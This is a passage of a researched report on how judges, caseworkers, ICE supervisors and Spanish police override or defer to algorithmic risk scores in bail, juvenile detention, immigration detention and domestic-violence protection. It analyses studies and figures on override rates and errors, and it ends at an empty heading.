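| Signature bond, all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The judge's decisions matched about 70% of recommendations even when the judge had not seen them. Showing the recommendations raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%, so a court that cited the 75.5% as evidence of the tool's influence would greatly exaggerate that influence. The printout moved some decisions towards cash bail and others away from it, so the overall share of signature bonds hardly changed. With the printout, the judge overrode 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. These rates are close to the 54% and 12% in the mid-Atlantic city.

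### Judge alone, judge with the score, and score alone

Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but they call this evidence only suggestive.

Ben-Michael and colleagues examined whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the printout. They counted a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant went on to miss court or offend, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment lets them measure the difference between the groups, because each group should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 70 in 100, and the judge gives signature bonds to 52 of those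 70 without the printout and 54 with it. The judge has then imposed needless cash bail on 18 people without the printout and 16 with it. The difference would still be 2 if the true share were 65 or 80.

They found no significant improvement, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. Seeing the recommendations also did not clearly make the judge better at choosing which ones to reject. Counts in the earlier paper by Imai and colleagues suggest about 2 fewer mistakes per 100 cases when mistakes are measured by new crimes, and about 2 more when they are measured by violent crimes alone. These differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

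The data covered only the first 12 months of a trial that assigned cases for about 30 months. They also changed between the two papers, which give the share of defendants who missed court as 29% and 18%. In addition, the same judge decided cases with and without the printout. If the judge learned from the printouts which facts raised a score and applied that knowledge to the other cases, the comparison would miss part of the tool's effect. The researchers tried to limit such spillovers by analysing only each defendant's first case.

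The trial had no group in which the score alone determined bail, but the data allow a partial comparison. If the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the researchers could see whether the defendant behaved. If the judge also imposed cash bail, the two decisions were equally right or wrong. The outcome needed for the comparison was missing only where the judge imposed cash bail against the recommendation, about 8% of cases. The researchers calculated the best and worst results the score could have had in those cases.

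Following the score automatically would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions, and to more total mistakes when the researchers counted missed court dates or violent crimes. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though that test dates from 2024 and models have improved a great deal since.

### The relative cost of the two mistakes

In Dane County the judge did better than the score, whereas in the mid-Atlantic city the algorithm did better than 90% of judges. Local circumstances may explain some of the difference. The Dane County results come from one judge, who could hear from both sides' lawyers and might have ranked in the top 10% elsewhere. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its algorithm using data on its own defendants.

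But the two studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, whereas the Wisconsin researchers compared a tool that recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants with a judge who imposed it on 25%. The judge may have done better by being more lenient rather than by predicting misconduct more accurately. Whether more leniency is an improvement depends on how heavily one weighs each kind of mistake.

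Ben-Michael and colleagues set the cost of a wrongful release at 1 and the cost of needless cash bail at a number they call ℓ. The total cost is then

wrongful releases + ℓ × needless cash bail.

They set ℓ at 1 when they count total mistakes, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Someone who considers a wrongful release four times as bad as the other mistake would set ℓ at 0.25.

Suppose that out of 100 defendants a judge wrongly releases 20 and needlessly imposes bail on 10. A harsher score would wrongly release only 15 but needlessly impose bail on 22. (These numbers are invented too.)

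| Cost of a wrongful release compared with needless bail | Judge | Score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (ℓ = 1) | 20 + 10 = 30 | 15 + 22 = 37 | Judge |
| Four times as high (ℓ = 0.25) | 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 | 15 + 5.5 = 20.5 | Score |

The ranking changes when a wrongful release is counted as 2.4 times as bad as needless bail. Two counties that weigh these errors differently could therefore disagree about whether the same judge's overrides for the same defendants corrected the tool or did damage. Imai and colleagues similarly find that the real tool's recommendations might be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is considered bad enough.

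The choice of ℓ matters much less when comparing the judge's decisions with and without the printout. The judge imposed cash bail at almost the same rate in both groups, so any change in one kind of mistake had to come with nearly the same change in the other.

Even with a perfect choice of ℓ, the calculation would treat cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would misbehave on a signature bond, whether or not the bail prevents the misbehavior. Some people pay cash bail, go home and misbehave anyway.

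### Screeners who caught errors and judges who did not look

Bail judges might simply be a poor example of human oversight. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better in one respect. They use a risk score to help decide whether to open an investigation into a report of possible abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, compares the displayed scores with the ones the system should have shown.

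The screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the computer fault, but they had information from the call and from case records, and could notice when a score did not fit it. So requiring approval for an override does not necessarily stop people from correcting a machine. However, a score that contradicts the file because of a computer fault is probably easier to spot than one that is slightly too high for a particular defendant. Also, even when a score was correct, following it may not have been right for the child.

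Judges elsewhere in the same state mostly ignored a tool meant to help them with sentencing. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), and heard the tool described as useless and a waste of time. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain this response, although it resembles algorithm aversion. The state's sentencing commission had changed the tool after years of opposition, counties had their own customs for pre-sentencing reports on defendants, and information about the tool did not reach judges properly.

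A duty to explain would work very differently in these two settings. An Allegheny screener who has noticed a mismatch can easily say what it is. A Pennsylvania judge who has never looked at the score has no reason for departing from it, so a rule requiring one would force her to look up the score or make up an explanation afterwards.

### Is there evidence of over-reliance?

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, concludes that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. It reports that judges often override the tools and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. It also cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the influence of recommendations declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing over their decisions.

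The evidence behind this conclusion is uneven. The review cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Nearly all the good studies are American. The review states that judges in Dane County followed the tool 70% of the time when they saw it. The figure in the trial's own table is 75.5%, and 70% is roughly the rate of agreement when the judge did not see it.

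Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue persuasively that judges do not automatically accept recommendations, but judges who override often may still rely on them too much. If most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did no better than a lottery, they probably rejected many sound recommendations and accepted many unsound ones. Recommendations can also have more than a modest effect, as Albright found in Kentucky.

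The review also contains little about offices that press officials to follow the machine. American bail judges can usually ignore a score without consequences for themselves, but a Shanghai police branch drops in a ranking when it leaves alerts open.

### What this means for a duty to explain

The same duty to explain overrides could improve decisions in one place and harm them in another. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants and 83% were released, so discouraging overrides would have changed which defendants were released more than how many. Most judges would probably have made better decisions, but the best judges would have lost some good ones. In Dane County, discouraging overrides would have pushed the judge towards a tool that recommended cash bail for many more people than the judge did and, if both kinds of mistake count equally,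 made more errors.

A duty to explain overrides would do more good if it mainly discouraged weak ones, but neither study shows that it would. The better and weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode equally often, so a form for every override would have given both groups the same extra work. The better judges might have minded it less because they had good reasons ready, but the weaker judges also had reasons ready, and those would have seemed acceptable in writing.

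*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Voters are a different audience from a supervisor who reads explanations, but the study offers some evidence that scrutiny leads judges to defer more, with no clear gain in accuracy.

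Recorded reasons could be useful if somebody checked them against results. A court might discover, for example, that overrides citing an out-of-state address did no better than chance, and tell its judges. But because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, a supervisor who reviewed overrides one by one would find mistakes only among the releases, and judges would learn that detention was safer. To avoid this, the court would have to compare groups of similar defendants who came before different judges, as Angelova and colleagues did.

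None of these studies randomised the duty to explain overrides, so they cannot show whether it would have changed or improved the judges' decisions. A court could test this with the method used in Dane County. It would show the recommendation in every case but require a written reason for overrides only in even-numbered cases. The court would need to count overrides, track what released defendants did in both groups, and decide beforehand how many needless detentions it would accept to prevent one wrongful release.

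## Overrides that need a supervisor: juvenile and immigration detention in the United States

Staff at many American juvenile detention centres need a written reason and a supervisor's signature to override a recommendation, whereas a Kentucky judge could override a bail recommendation with two words on the phone. Managers at the centres also track how often staff override. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has had supervisors review its risk tool's recommendations too. Both systems concern detention rather than decisions about whom to arrest or charge. Juvenile screening determines where an arrested child waits for court, and ICE's tool covers civil detention, in which the government holds people while it tries to deport them.

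### Scoring an arrested child

The most widely copied model for juvenile screening comes from the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a children's charity that launched its Juvenile Detention Alternatives Initiative in 1993. American children have no constitutional right to bail, and state laws often allow officials to lock them up on grounds as broad as the child's own protection. The foundation wanted narrower local rules, and its practice guide, *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (Steinhart, 2006), explains how judges, prosecutors, public defenders, police and probation staff can together write them as a points score.

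Nearly every site set its point values by agreement, using risk factors that researchers had tested elsewhere. Only New York City used a statistical method. All the forms give weight to the current offence, although Steinhart notes that there is little research evidence that its seriousness predicts reoffending.

Steinhart reproduces the form from Santa Clara County, California. Suppose police arrest 15-year-old Devon for stealing a car and resisting arrest. A juvenile court found 20 months ago that he had committed a felony, but he is no longer under its supervision and has had no other arrests in the past year. His mother can collect him.

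| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Felony property crime, including car theft | 5 |
| Felony finding in the last 36 months | 3 |
| More than one alleged offence | 1 |
| No arrest or citation in the last year | −1 |
| Parent can take responsibility immediately | −1 |
| Total | 7 |

The county releases children who score 0 to 6, puts those who score 7 to 9 on restricted release, and detains those who score 10 or more. Devon would go home under restrictions.

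If Devon's mother does not answer the phone, he scores 8. That still means restricted release, but a probation officer could tick a box for a parent who "cannot be located" and detain him with a supervisor's approval. If Devon were still a ward of the court for the earlier felony, his record would count for 5 points instead of 3. He would then score 9 with his mother available and 10 without her, so the unanswered call would put him in detention without an override. The override rate depends partly on whether the designers include a fact in the score or list it as a reason for overriding it.

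Some cases bypass the cut-offs. California law requires detention for children aged 14 or older charged with certain serious crimes or with using a gun in a felony. The form has other special categories, including some warrants and failures on electronic monitoring. Steinhart advises counties to keep such lists short, because children in these categories are detained whatever their score.

A supervisor must sign any decision that goes against the score. An officer who wants to detain a child despite the score can tick one of three common reasons, all to do with the child's home, or write in another. For release, the officer always has to write the reason. This makes detention slightly easier to justify than release, even though the programme is meant to reduce detention.

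### What a high override rate can reveal

Steinhart defines the detain override rate as the share of children scoring below the detention cut-off whom staff detain anyway. If 120 of 200 children score below the cut-off and staff detain 30 of those 120, the rate is 25%. Dividing by all 200 would make the rate look better, at 15%, because the total includes 80 children whom the score had already marked for detention.

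The National Council on Crime and Delinquency, which designed several early forms, proposed a maximum detention override rate of 15%, and the foundation's advisers generally suggested 15% to 20%. Steinhart treats any rate above 25% as a sign that the system needs immediate repair. New sites often started above 50%, though release overrides were rare. The limits come from the programme's practical experience, not from a study showing that counties with fewer overrides make better decisions.

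Staff resistance was one of several causes of high override rates. Some parents were slow to collect their children or refused to. Some counties reserved the middle scores for alternatives such as home confinement before they had set any up, so officers detained children with those scores by default. Staff also used overrides when a form omitted an offence they considered serious.

Each cause needs a different remedy, so the recorded reason must be specific. Steinhart recommends separate boxes for parents whom staff cannot find, parents who cannot come immediately and parents who refuse. A manager could respond to the first problem with more phone calls, but would learn little from a reason as broad as "danger to others". Several sites lowered their override rates by recording reasons, checking who was overriding and why, requiring supervisors' approval, getting parents to respond sooner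 and making better use of alternatives to detention.

The pressure applies mainly to overrides towards detention, which the programme's designers distrusted. As in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this pressure can improve decisions, but only if the score is reasonable, and a low override rate does not show that it is. One group drafted a form that set the detention cut-off at 8 points and gave every felony at least 8. Staff who followed that draft would have filled the detention centre with very few overrides.

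Multnomah County, Oregon, used a form that added 7 points, on a 12-point scale, for having "no known community ties". Monitoring showed that this penalty fell heavily on Latino children, who were reluctant to reveal where their undocumented parents lived. The county cut it to 3 points. Counting overrides would not have exposed the problem, because staff were following the score when they detained those children.

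### Lowering the rate without changing decisions

Staff can also reduce overrides on paper, much as a Shanghai police branch can close alerts to improve its ranking. Some counties did not count a child as detained during the first few hours in custody. If that grace period were long enough, a low-scoring child could spend the night in a cell and still be recorded as released. An officer who wants to detain a child with 9 points might also decide that the alleged conduct was "particularly severe", which adds the tenth point.

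In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) documents similar behaviour among officers who prepare bail recommendations for adults. In Virginia, they must justify a formal override to the court in writing. Many pretrial workers told her that they also adjusted the tool's inputs or outputs informally, sometimes without leaving a digital trace. One factor is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and an officer said he did not care whether the job was on the books. That is sensible if the aim is to measure how the person spends their time. But another officer could score the same defendant as unemployed, and neither choice would count as an override.

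The best check on a juvenile form is to follow released children and count new offences and missed hearings. Steinhart recommends this but says sites rarely did it, usually because they were satisfied with falling admissions.

### Recent figures

Santa Cruz County, California, one of the foundation's first model sites, scores every child brought to its detention centre (Berman, 2024, *Juvenile Hall Annual Report 2024*). The average number held there fell from 18.4 in 2014 to 9 in 2024. The county attributes a 58% drop in admissions since 2013 partly to a "low percentage of detention overrides". The programme may well have helped, but juvenile arrests also fell sharply across California in those years.

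Indiana law requires an annual report on overrides of detention tools. The *Report of Local Policies & Procedures Regarding the Use of Secure Detention* (2025), from the state's youth justice oversight committee (YJOC), covers 5,946 assessments between July 2024 and June 2025. Counties detained 79% of high-risk children, 57% of moderate-risk children and 46% of low-risk children. The committee presents this pattern as evidence that the tool works. Detention rates rise with risk, as they should, but detaining nearly half of the low-risk group is hard to reconcile with the Casey programme's aims.

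A low risk level is a prediction, not a recommendation to release, so the 46% is not an override rate in Steinhart's sense. Indiana law also allows detention for other reasons, for example when nobody can find a parent. Some children had a second assessment with a Casey-style screening tool, and counties detained only 59% of those for whom it recommended detention. In the other cases, officials may have disagreed with the recommendation or had nowhere to put the child. In the committee's survey, 82% of counties said they had at some point decided to detain a child but been unable to.

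Nebraska's figures allow a rough estimate of the true override rate. According to the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Juvenile Probation Quarterly Outcome Report* (2026), the state screened 429 children from April to June 2026. It apparently released 34% of them or sent them to an alternative, and 75% of those it detained apparently met the screening criteria. That implies that it detained about 283 children, 71 of whom did not meet the criteria. Even if the 146 children it did not detain all scored below the cut-off too, staff detained 71 of 217 children eligible for release, or about 33%, which is above Steinhart's warning level.

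Los Angeles County detained 136 of the 147 young people it processed in November 2025 (93%), but very few of those detentions could be overrides. Serious offences, firearms, warrants and a few other listed categories account for 127 of them, which leaves at most nine. Police may have released most of the young people in less serious cases before intake, which would raise the detention rate.

### ICE's Risk Classification Assessment

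The Department of Homeland Security introduced ICE's Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in January 2013. Koulish and Evans (2022) write in *Punishing with Impunity* that the department meant the tool to curb detention by reserving it for people who might flee or endanger others.

Immigration law makes detention mandatory for some people, including those convicted of listed crimes. For others, ICE has to assess flight risk and danger case by case. It can then detain the person, set a bond of at least $1,500 or grant release on conditions. The tool was most useful for people whose detention was not mandatory.

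An officer asked each new detainee dozens of questions, which could take half an hour or more, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The software combined the answers with criminal and immigration records and rated the person's danger and flight risk as low, medium or high. It originally made one of four recommendations: release, detention with a suggested bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor.

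According to Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, the ICE officer agreed with the tool's recommendation or gave reasons for disagreeing. A supervisor then reviewed the recommendation and the officer's response and made the final decision. Juvenile centres use supervisors to restrain officers who want to detain low-scoring children, but ICE's tool could limit detention only if supervisors were willing to follow it.

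The department's inspector general concluded in February 2015 that the assessment took a lot of time and resources and was not effective at determining whom to release or on what conditions.

### Changing the rules to match the decisions

ICE kept the scoring method to itself until Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, published it. The agency could change the points for each fact, the seriousness assigned to each crime, the cut-offs between risk levels, and the recommendation attached to each combination of levels. Koulish and Evans identify four main versions:

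| In force from | What changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | First version, with four possible recommendations | Reflected the Obama administration's enforcement priorities |
| December 2013 | New scoring rules | Accommodated supervisors' disagreements with the tool |
| February 2015 | Recommendations to offer bond ended | Reflected new priorities, known as "felons, not families" |
| June 2017 | Recommendations to release ended | Reflected the Trump administration's detention policy |

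The second version is the clearest case of an agency changing a tool because its officials kept overriding it. Such a change may be justified. The Dutch prosecution service planned to revise its scores in response to recorded reasons for overrides, and Steinhart advises counties to adjust a form that omits something important. The new rules would have improved the tool if the people whom ICE supervisors refused to release were more likely to flee, but if the supervisors were too cautious, the rules turned their mistakes into recommendations. Only data on what happened to similar people after release could show which was the case.

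The 2017 change is harder to defend as a correction. *Risk Assessment as Policy* dates it to 5 June, after which the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, which followed up a Reuters report, the department told reporters that it had removed "release" to align ICE's procedures with President Trump's executive order on border security. The order called for an end to "catch and release". An ICE spokesman stressed that staff could still override the tool.

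A government can legitimately change how it weighs a needless detention against a missed hearing. But ICE's change to the tool's recommendations did not depend on any new finding about risk. It applied even to people whom the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk, and ICE did not claim that those ratings were wrong.

Koulish and Evans report that officers began to disagree with the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the change, and argue that this dissent led to it. But the executive order signed in January could have caused both the dissent and the change. Either way, the new rule changed what counted as an override. Suppose supervisors detain 98 of 100 low-risk people. If the tool recommends release for all of them, there are 98 overrides, and anyone who reads the figures can see that the agency is rejecting its own tool. If the tool recommends detention,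 the same decisions produce only two overrides. The duty to explain also moves from officers who want to detain a low-risk person to officers who want to release one.

A juvenile detention centre could in theory do the same by lowering its cut-off. But under Steinhart's model, judges and public defenders sit in the group that sets the points, and they could object. ICE changed its rules without judges or public defenders. When one agency controls both the threshold and the decisions, outsiders learn more from the share of people detained at each risk level than from the override rate. Even that comparison can mislead, because the agency may also change who counts as low risk. ICE, for example, had given less weight to community ties in its flight score and more to facts such as the date of entry.

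### The New York lawsuit and the position since

A class action against ICE's New York office, first brought as *Velesaca v. Decker*, centred on detention rates by risk level. Judge Hellerstein's 2020 opinion in *Velesaca v. Wolf* summarises the plaintiffs' figures. The office released nearly half of the people whom the tool rated low risk in 2013 and 2014, but only about 2% between mid-2017 and September 2019. The plaintiffs also claimed that immigration judges later granted bond to about 40% of the people whose requests they heard.

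The ACLU, a civil liberties group, alleged in the complaint that the office treated a recommendation to detain as effectively binding, and that supervisors almost always ordered detention when the tool referred a case to them. ICE denied having a blanket policy of refusing release. Removing the release recommendation cannot by itself explain the fall to 2%, because supervisors could release people throughout, and the new administration was pressing for more detention at the same time.

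In March 2020 Judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction that required ICE's New York office, while the case continued, to make custody decisions under policies no stricter than those in place before June 2017. In December 2020 the plaintiffs asked him to enforce the order, arguing that ICE was not complying (NYCLU 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union's brief).

It is unclear how much ICE relied on the tool in 2025 and 2026, and Koulish and Evans's data end in 2019. In July 2025 the agency began interpreting mandatory detention much more broadly, so that people who had entered the country without inspection had to stay in custody without bond while they fought deportation. Many federal judges rejected that interpretation. Where ICE applied it, a low risk score could no longer lead to release on bond.

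## Spain's VioGén police risk scores for domestic violence

Unlike ICE supervisors, who could overrule their risk tool in either direction, Spanish police can raise but not lower the risk level set by VioGén, the interior ministry's system for tracking domestic violence. The level determines how closely police protect a woman who has suffered abuse, and it also goes to the judge who decides on a protection order. Police and courts decide separately, under criminal law, whether to arrest the man.

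The ministry launched VioGén in 2007 for cases of what Spanish law calls gender violence, meaning violence by a man against his current or former wife or girlfriend. According to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), Spain's two national police forces must use it, while regional and local forces may join. The Basque and Catalan police have their own tools.

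### From the police station to the court

The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets out the current rules. It took effect on 30 June 2025, along with new software called VioGén 2. The officers investigating the case complete a questionnaire before the woman leaves the station, even if she has not made a formal complaint. The questionnaire covers the recent violence, any earlier violence, the man, the woman and her children. Its indicators include threats, extreme jealousy, the man's addictions and the woman's wish to leave him.

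Officers mark each indicator as present, absent or unknown. They must not let the woman fill in the form herself, and they should try to check her account with witnesses, relatives and documents. They can repeat the assessment for up to 72 hours as they learn more, and only the last version goes into the police report.

A formula then turns the answers into a risk level. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early stages, called it a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to the items that research links most closely to repeat violence. He declined to disclose the exact formula, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a woman's score, as a lawyer could with Kentucky's old bail score. The 2025 rules exclude machine learning, so the cut-offs do not change as new cases come in.

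Each level carries compulsory police measures, on top of those for the levels below it:

| Level | Examples of police measures | Routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency contacts, calls or visits, asking the man to hand in licensed guns | Within 60 days if a court order is in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional random patrols at her home, workplace and children's schools | Within 30 days |
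| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, intensive monitoring of the man | Within 72 hours |

These intervals begin after a first reassessment. For medium, high and extreme cases, police normally do this once a court has ruled on protection, and at most 15 days after the original score. If the woman makes a new complaint or the man breaks a court order, police start again with the full questionnaire.

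The software also writes a report for the judge and the prosecutor that lists every answer and the resulting level. If the answers match a pattern associated with very serious or lethal violence, the software adds a warning and recommends that the court order a further evaluation. After a reassessment, police notify the court only if the level has gone up.

Police can protect a woman without waiting for a judge, but her score can affect a judge's decision. AlgorithmWatch describes a case in which a judge refused a woman's request for protection partly because her score was low. Her two children were later killed. The score can also lead to restrictions on the alleged abuser. At the high risk level, police must ask the prosecution service to seek a tracking device for him, even if he has not been convicted of anything.

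### An override in one direction

Officers may raise the level displayed by the software, both initially and after each reassessment, if they think the woman needs more protection because of signs that the form does not capture. Other passages of the 2025 instruction describe the officer as making the final decision, whether or not the officer agrees with the software, but the provisions on changing a level mention only increases. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch described the same power under the previous protocol.

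An officer who thinks a risk level is too high has to wait for a reassessment, when new answers may lower it. If the case has a lethality warning and a medium or high level, the officer must wait at least seven days. The Interior Ministry wanted to prevent the level from dropping sharply while the woman was still in the most dangerous period.

The instruction gives grounds for raising a risk level but does not expressly require officers to write down their reasons. They may add any observations they see fit. The rules on withdrawing protection are stricter. If police close a case because they have been unable to find the woman for three months, or because she has repeatedly refused protection, they must record the specific cause and their efforts, and inform the judge and the prosecutor. Officers therefore have to explain some decisions that reduce a woman's protection, but have little duty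 to explain decisions that increase it.

This arrangement is reasonable if failing to protect a woman in danger is much worse than protecting one who was safe. But patrols are limited. Suppose a force has 1,000 cases, of which the software rates 170 medium or higher, and officers raise another 50 from low to medium. The number of women entitled to patrols grows by 29%, and officers can't free up any patrols by lowering the levels they consider too high. The force has to spread the same staff over 220 women or find more staff.

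### What the 95% figure measures

The best-known statistic about VioGén is that officers accept its score 95% of the time. Many people know it from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas took the figure from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona, who later contributed to the ministry's own book on risk assessment, so it is not a hostile estimate.

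The figure, though, predates the protocols the ministry introduced in August 2016 (Gobierno de España, *Respuesta del Gobierno*, 2016), March 2019 and June 2025, so it doesn't show how often officers accept a risk level from VioGén 2.

It is also unclear what the 95% is a share of, because Eticas writes in one place that 95% of scores remained unaltered and in another that 95% of officers chose not to alter the score. If 100 officers each assessed 20 women and together changed 100 of the 2,000 scores, 95% of scores would be unaltered. But the share of officers who never changed a score could be anywhere from 0%, if each officer changed one, to 95%, if five officers changed all of theirs. AlgorithmWatch gives the figure as a share of cases, which seems the more likely meaning.

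Even with the right denominator, a high agreement rate does not show that officers defer to the software, and the one-way rule makes this rate even harder to interpret. Suppose officers in one district receive 1,000 scores and consider 50 too low and 100 too high. They raise the 50 but cannot lower the other 100. Their acceptance rate is 95%, although they disagreed with 150 scores and acted on every disagreement that the rules allowed. Officers in another district also receive 1,000 scores and consider 200 too low, but raise only 50. Their acceptance rate is also 95%, and they have deferred to the software 150 times.

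Officers also supply the answers that the software scores. An officer who expects a high risk level can mark a doubtful indicator "present", and one who thinks the danger is exaggerated can mark it "unknown". As with the informal adjustments in Virginia, neither answer would count as an override, and marking "unknown" could get around the ban on lowering a level.

Officers may still defer somewhat to the software, because they see its risk level before deciding whether to raise it, and this can anchor their judgment. One test would be to compare how often busy and less busy units raise the level for similar women.

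### The work that follows a higher level

Eticas suggests that workload is part of the explanation, citing Estévez Mendoza (2020) for the idea that officers become less willing to question the system when they have more to do. Eticas introduces this idea with "some suggest", so it is better to treat it as a plausible hypothesis than as a measured effect.

The rules give a busy officer a reason not to raise a woman's risk level. Raising it from medium to high means reassessing her case every week instead of every month, and checking on the man much more often. Raising it from high to extreme means protecting her in person around the clock, which takes more than four officers working 40-hour weeks, even with only one on guard at a time. If a unit can't provide what a level requires, its officers must tell whoever controls the resources and record the problem in VioGén.

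Raising a risk level in VioGén creates weeks of extra police work, whereas a Kentucky judge could override a recommendation with a few words on the phone. Having to write a reason would therefore make little difference to an officer deciding whether to raise a level, and removing that duty would not do much to encourage justified increases. The best way to encourage them would be to give units enough staff to do the extra work.

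Lack of time also affects the score. The ministry accepts that VioGén's accuracy depends closely on the quality of the answers, and it tells officers to limit how many indicators they mark as unknown. A hurried officer will probably call fewer witnesses and leave more indicators unknown. She will then also have less information of her own to help her notice that the risk level is wrong.

Fear of blame should push officers to raise risk levels, since a killing attracts far more attention than an unnecessary patrol. But an officer who accepted a low level can say they followed the software. Eticas argues that it is unclear who is responsible for the level of protection. The 2025 instruction makes the police responsible for the decision, so they have to answer for a score whose formula the ministry has not published.

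### Killings after low scores

A New York Times investigation, republished by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), reports that 247 women had been killed since 2007 after VioGén assessed them. One was Lobna Hemid, whose husband murdered her after VioGén rated her at low risk. The reporters also found that in 55 of 98 homicides, the woman had scored as negligible or low risk. Those 98 killings took place between 2010 and 2022, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law.

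The 55 out of 98 is the share of murdered women who had low scores, not the share of VioGén's scores that were wrong. Working out how often a low score is followed by a killing requires counting all the women who received a low score, and most women did. Of the 92,000 active cases in 2024, 83% were rated as involving little risk.

A rough calculation shows the difference. By January 2025 police had used VioGén for about 831,500 women, so 247 deaths is about 3 in every 10,000. For 100,000 women, that makes about 30 deaths. If 83% of the women had low scores, and 56% of the deaths (55 out of 98) were among them, the result is:

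| Level | Women | Killed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible or low | 83,000 | 17 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Medium or higher | 17,000 | 13 | 1 in 1,300 |

On these figures, women at the higher levels were almost four times as likely to be killed. The estimate is crude because the 83% comes from a single year, while the killings span more than a decade. The 83% is also a share of cases rather than women, and the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025) counts a woman abused by two men as two cases. Police protection may also have saved some women at the higher levels, in which case the difference in danger before protection was larger.

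The ministry can fairly argue from these numbers that killings are too rare for any questionnaire to predict well. To guard the 17 women in the top row, police would have had to guard all 83,000. Critics can reply just as fairly that a system meant to direct protection to the women in most danger gave more than half of those who died one of its lowest levels. The Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law argues that a higher level might have saved some of them. That is possible, but the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman who was killed after being rated medium risk.

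Repeat violence is a better test, because it is much more common and is what the basic score was built to predict. According to The Star, about 8% of women rated negligible risk and 14% of those rated low risk reported being harmed again. The rate was higher for the higher rating, as it should be, but few people would call an 8% risk negligible. The true rates are presumably higher, because women do not report every attack.

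The rates for higher levels are harder to interpret because the score triggers protection, which changes the outcome. Suppose 30% of women rated high would be attacked again without protection, and patrols cut this to 15%. That would be almost the same as the 14% for women rated low, and the score would seem useless because police had acted on it. Unlike in the bail studies, researchers can in principle see everyone's outcome, but they can't see what it would have been without protection.

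### Outside audits and the ministry's own studies

González Álvarez and colleagues describe three phases of research behind the forms: an observational study, the construction and validation of the protocol, and tests of their robustness. They also discuss adding a separate scale for the risk of homicide to the one for repeat violence. This was sensible because a high risk of repeat violence does not necessarily mean a high risk of homicide.

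Eticas objects that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped develop it or who work for the ministry or the police. That does not make the results wrong, but independent researchers could not check them because the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness by 2024 and had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm.

In 2018 Eticas offered to audit VioGén from the inside, confidentially and free of charge, but the ministry did not take up the offer. Eticas then spent seven months on an external audit, without access to the code or data, working with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Of the women interviewed, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their own score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. The interviews are good evidence that police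 often failed to explain the result to the women concerned. They can't show how accurate the scores were, and women reached through a support network may differ from others assessed by VioGén.

The audit also identified 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had previously reported abuse. According to the BBC, those recorded in VioGén had been rated at negligible or medium risk. The 71 can't be a full count, since the official figure is 247. Eticas cites a total of 1,126 women killed by partners or former partners in those years. Most of them had probably never been assessed in VioGén, so a more accurate score could not have protected them.

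The main argument for VioGén is that police can't guard everyone and need a consistent way to choose whom to protect. The system also lets police keep track of a victim who moves to another region, which AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes as unique to Spain. The same article reports gaps in police training, but quotes Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such instruments, calling VioGén "among the best things available". His view counts strongly in its favour, but comparing instruments does not show how VioGén compares with trained officers working without a score, or whether officers correct its mistakes.

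### What VioGén 2 changed

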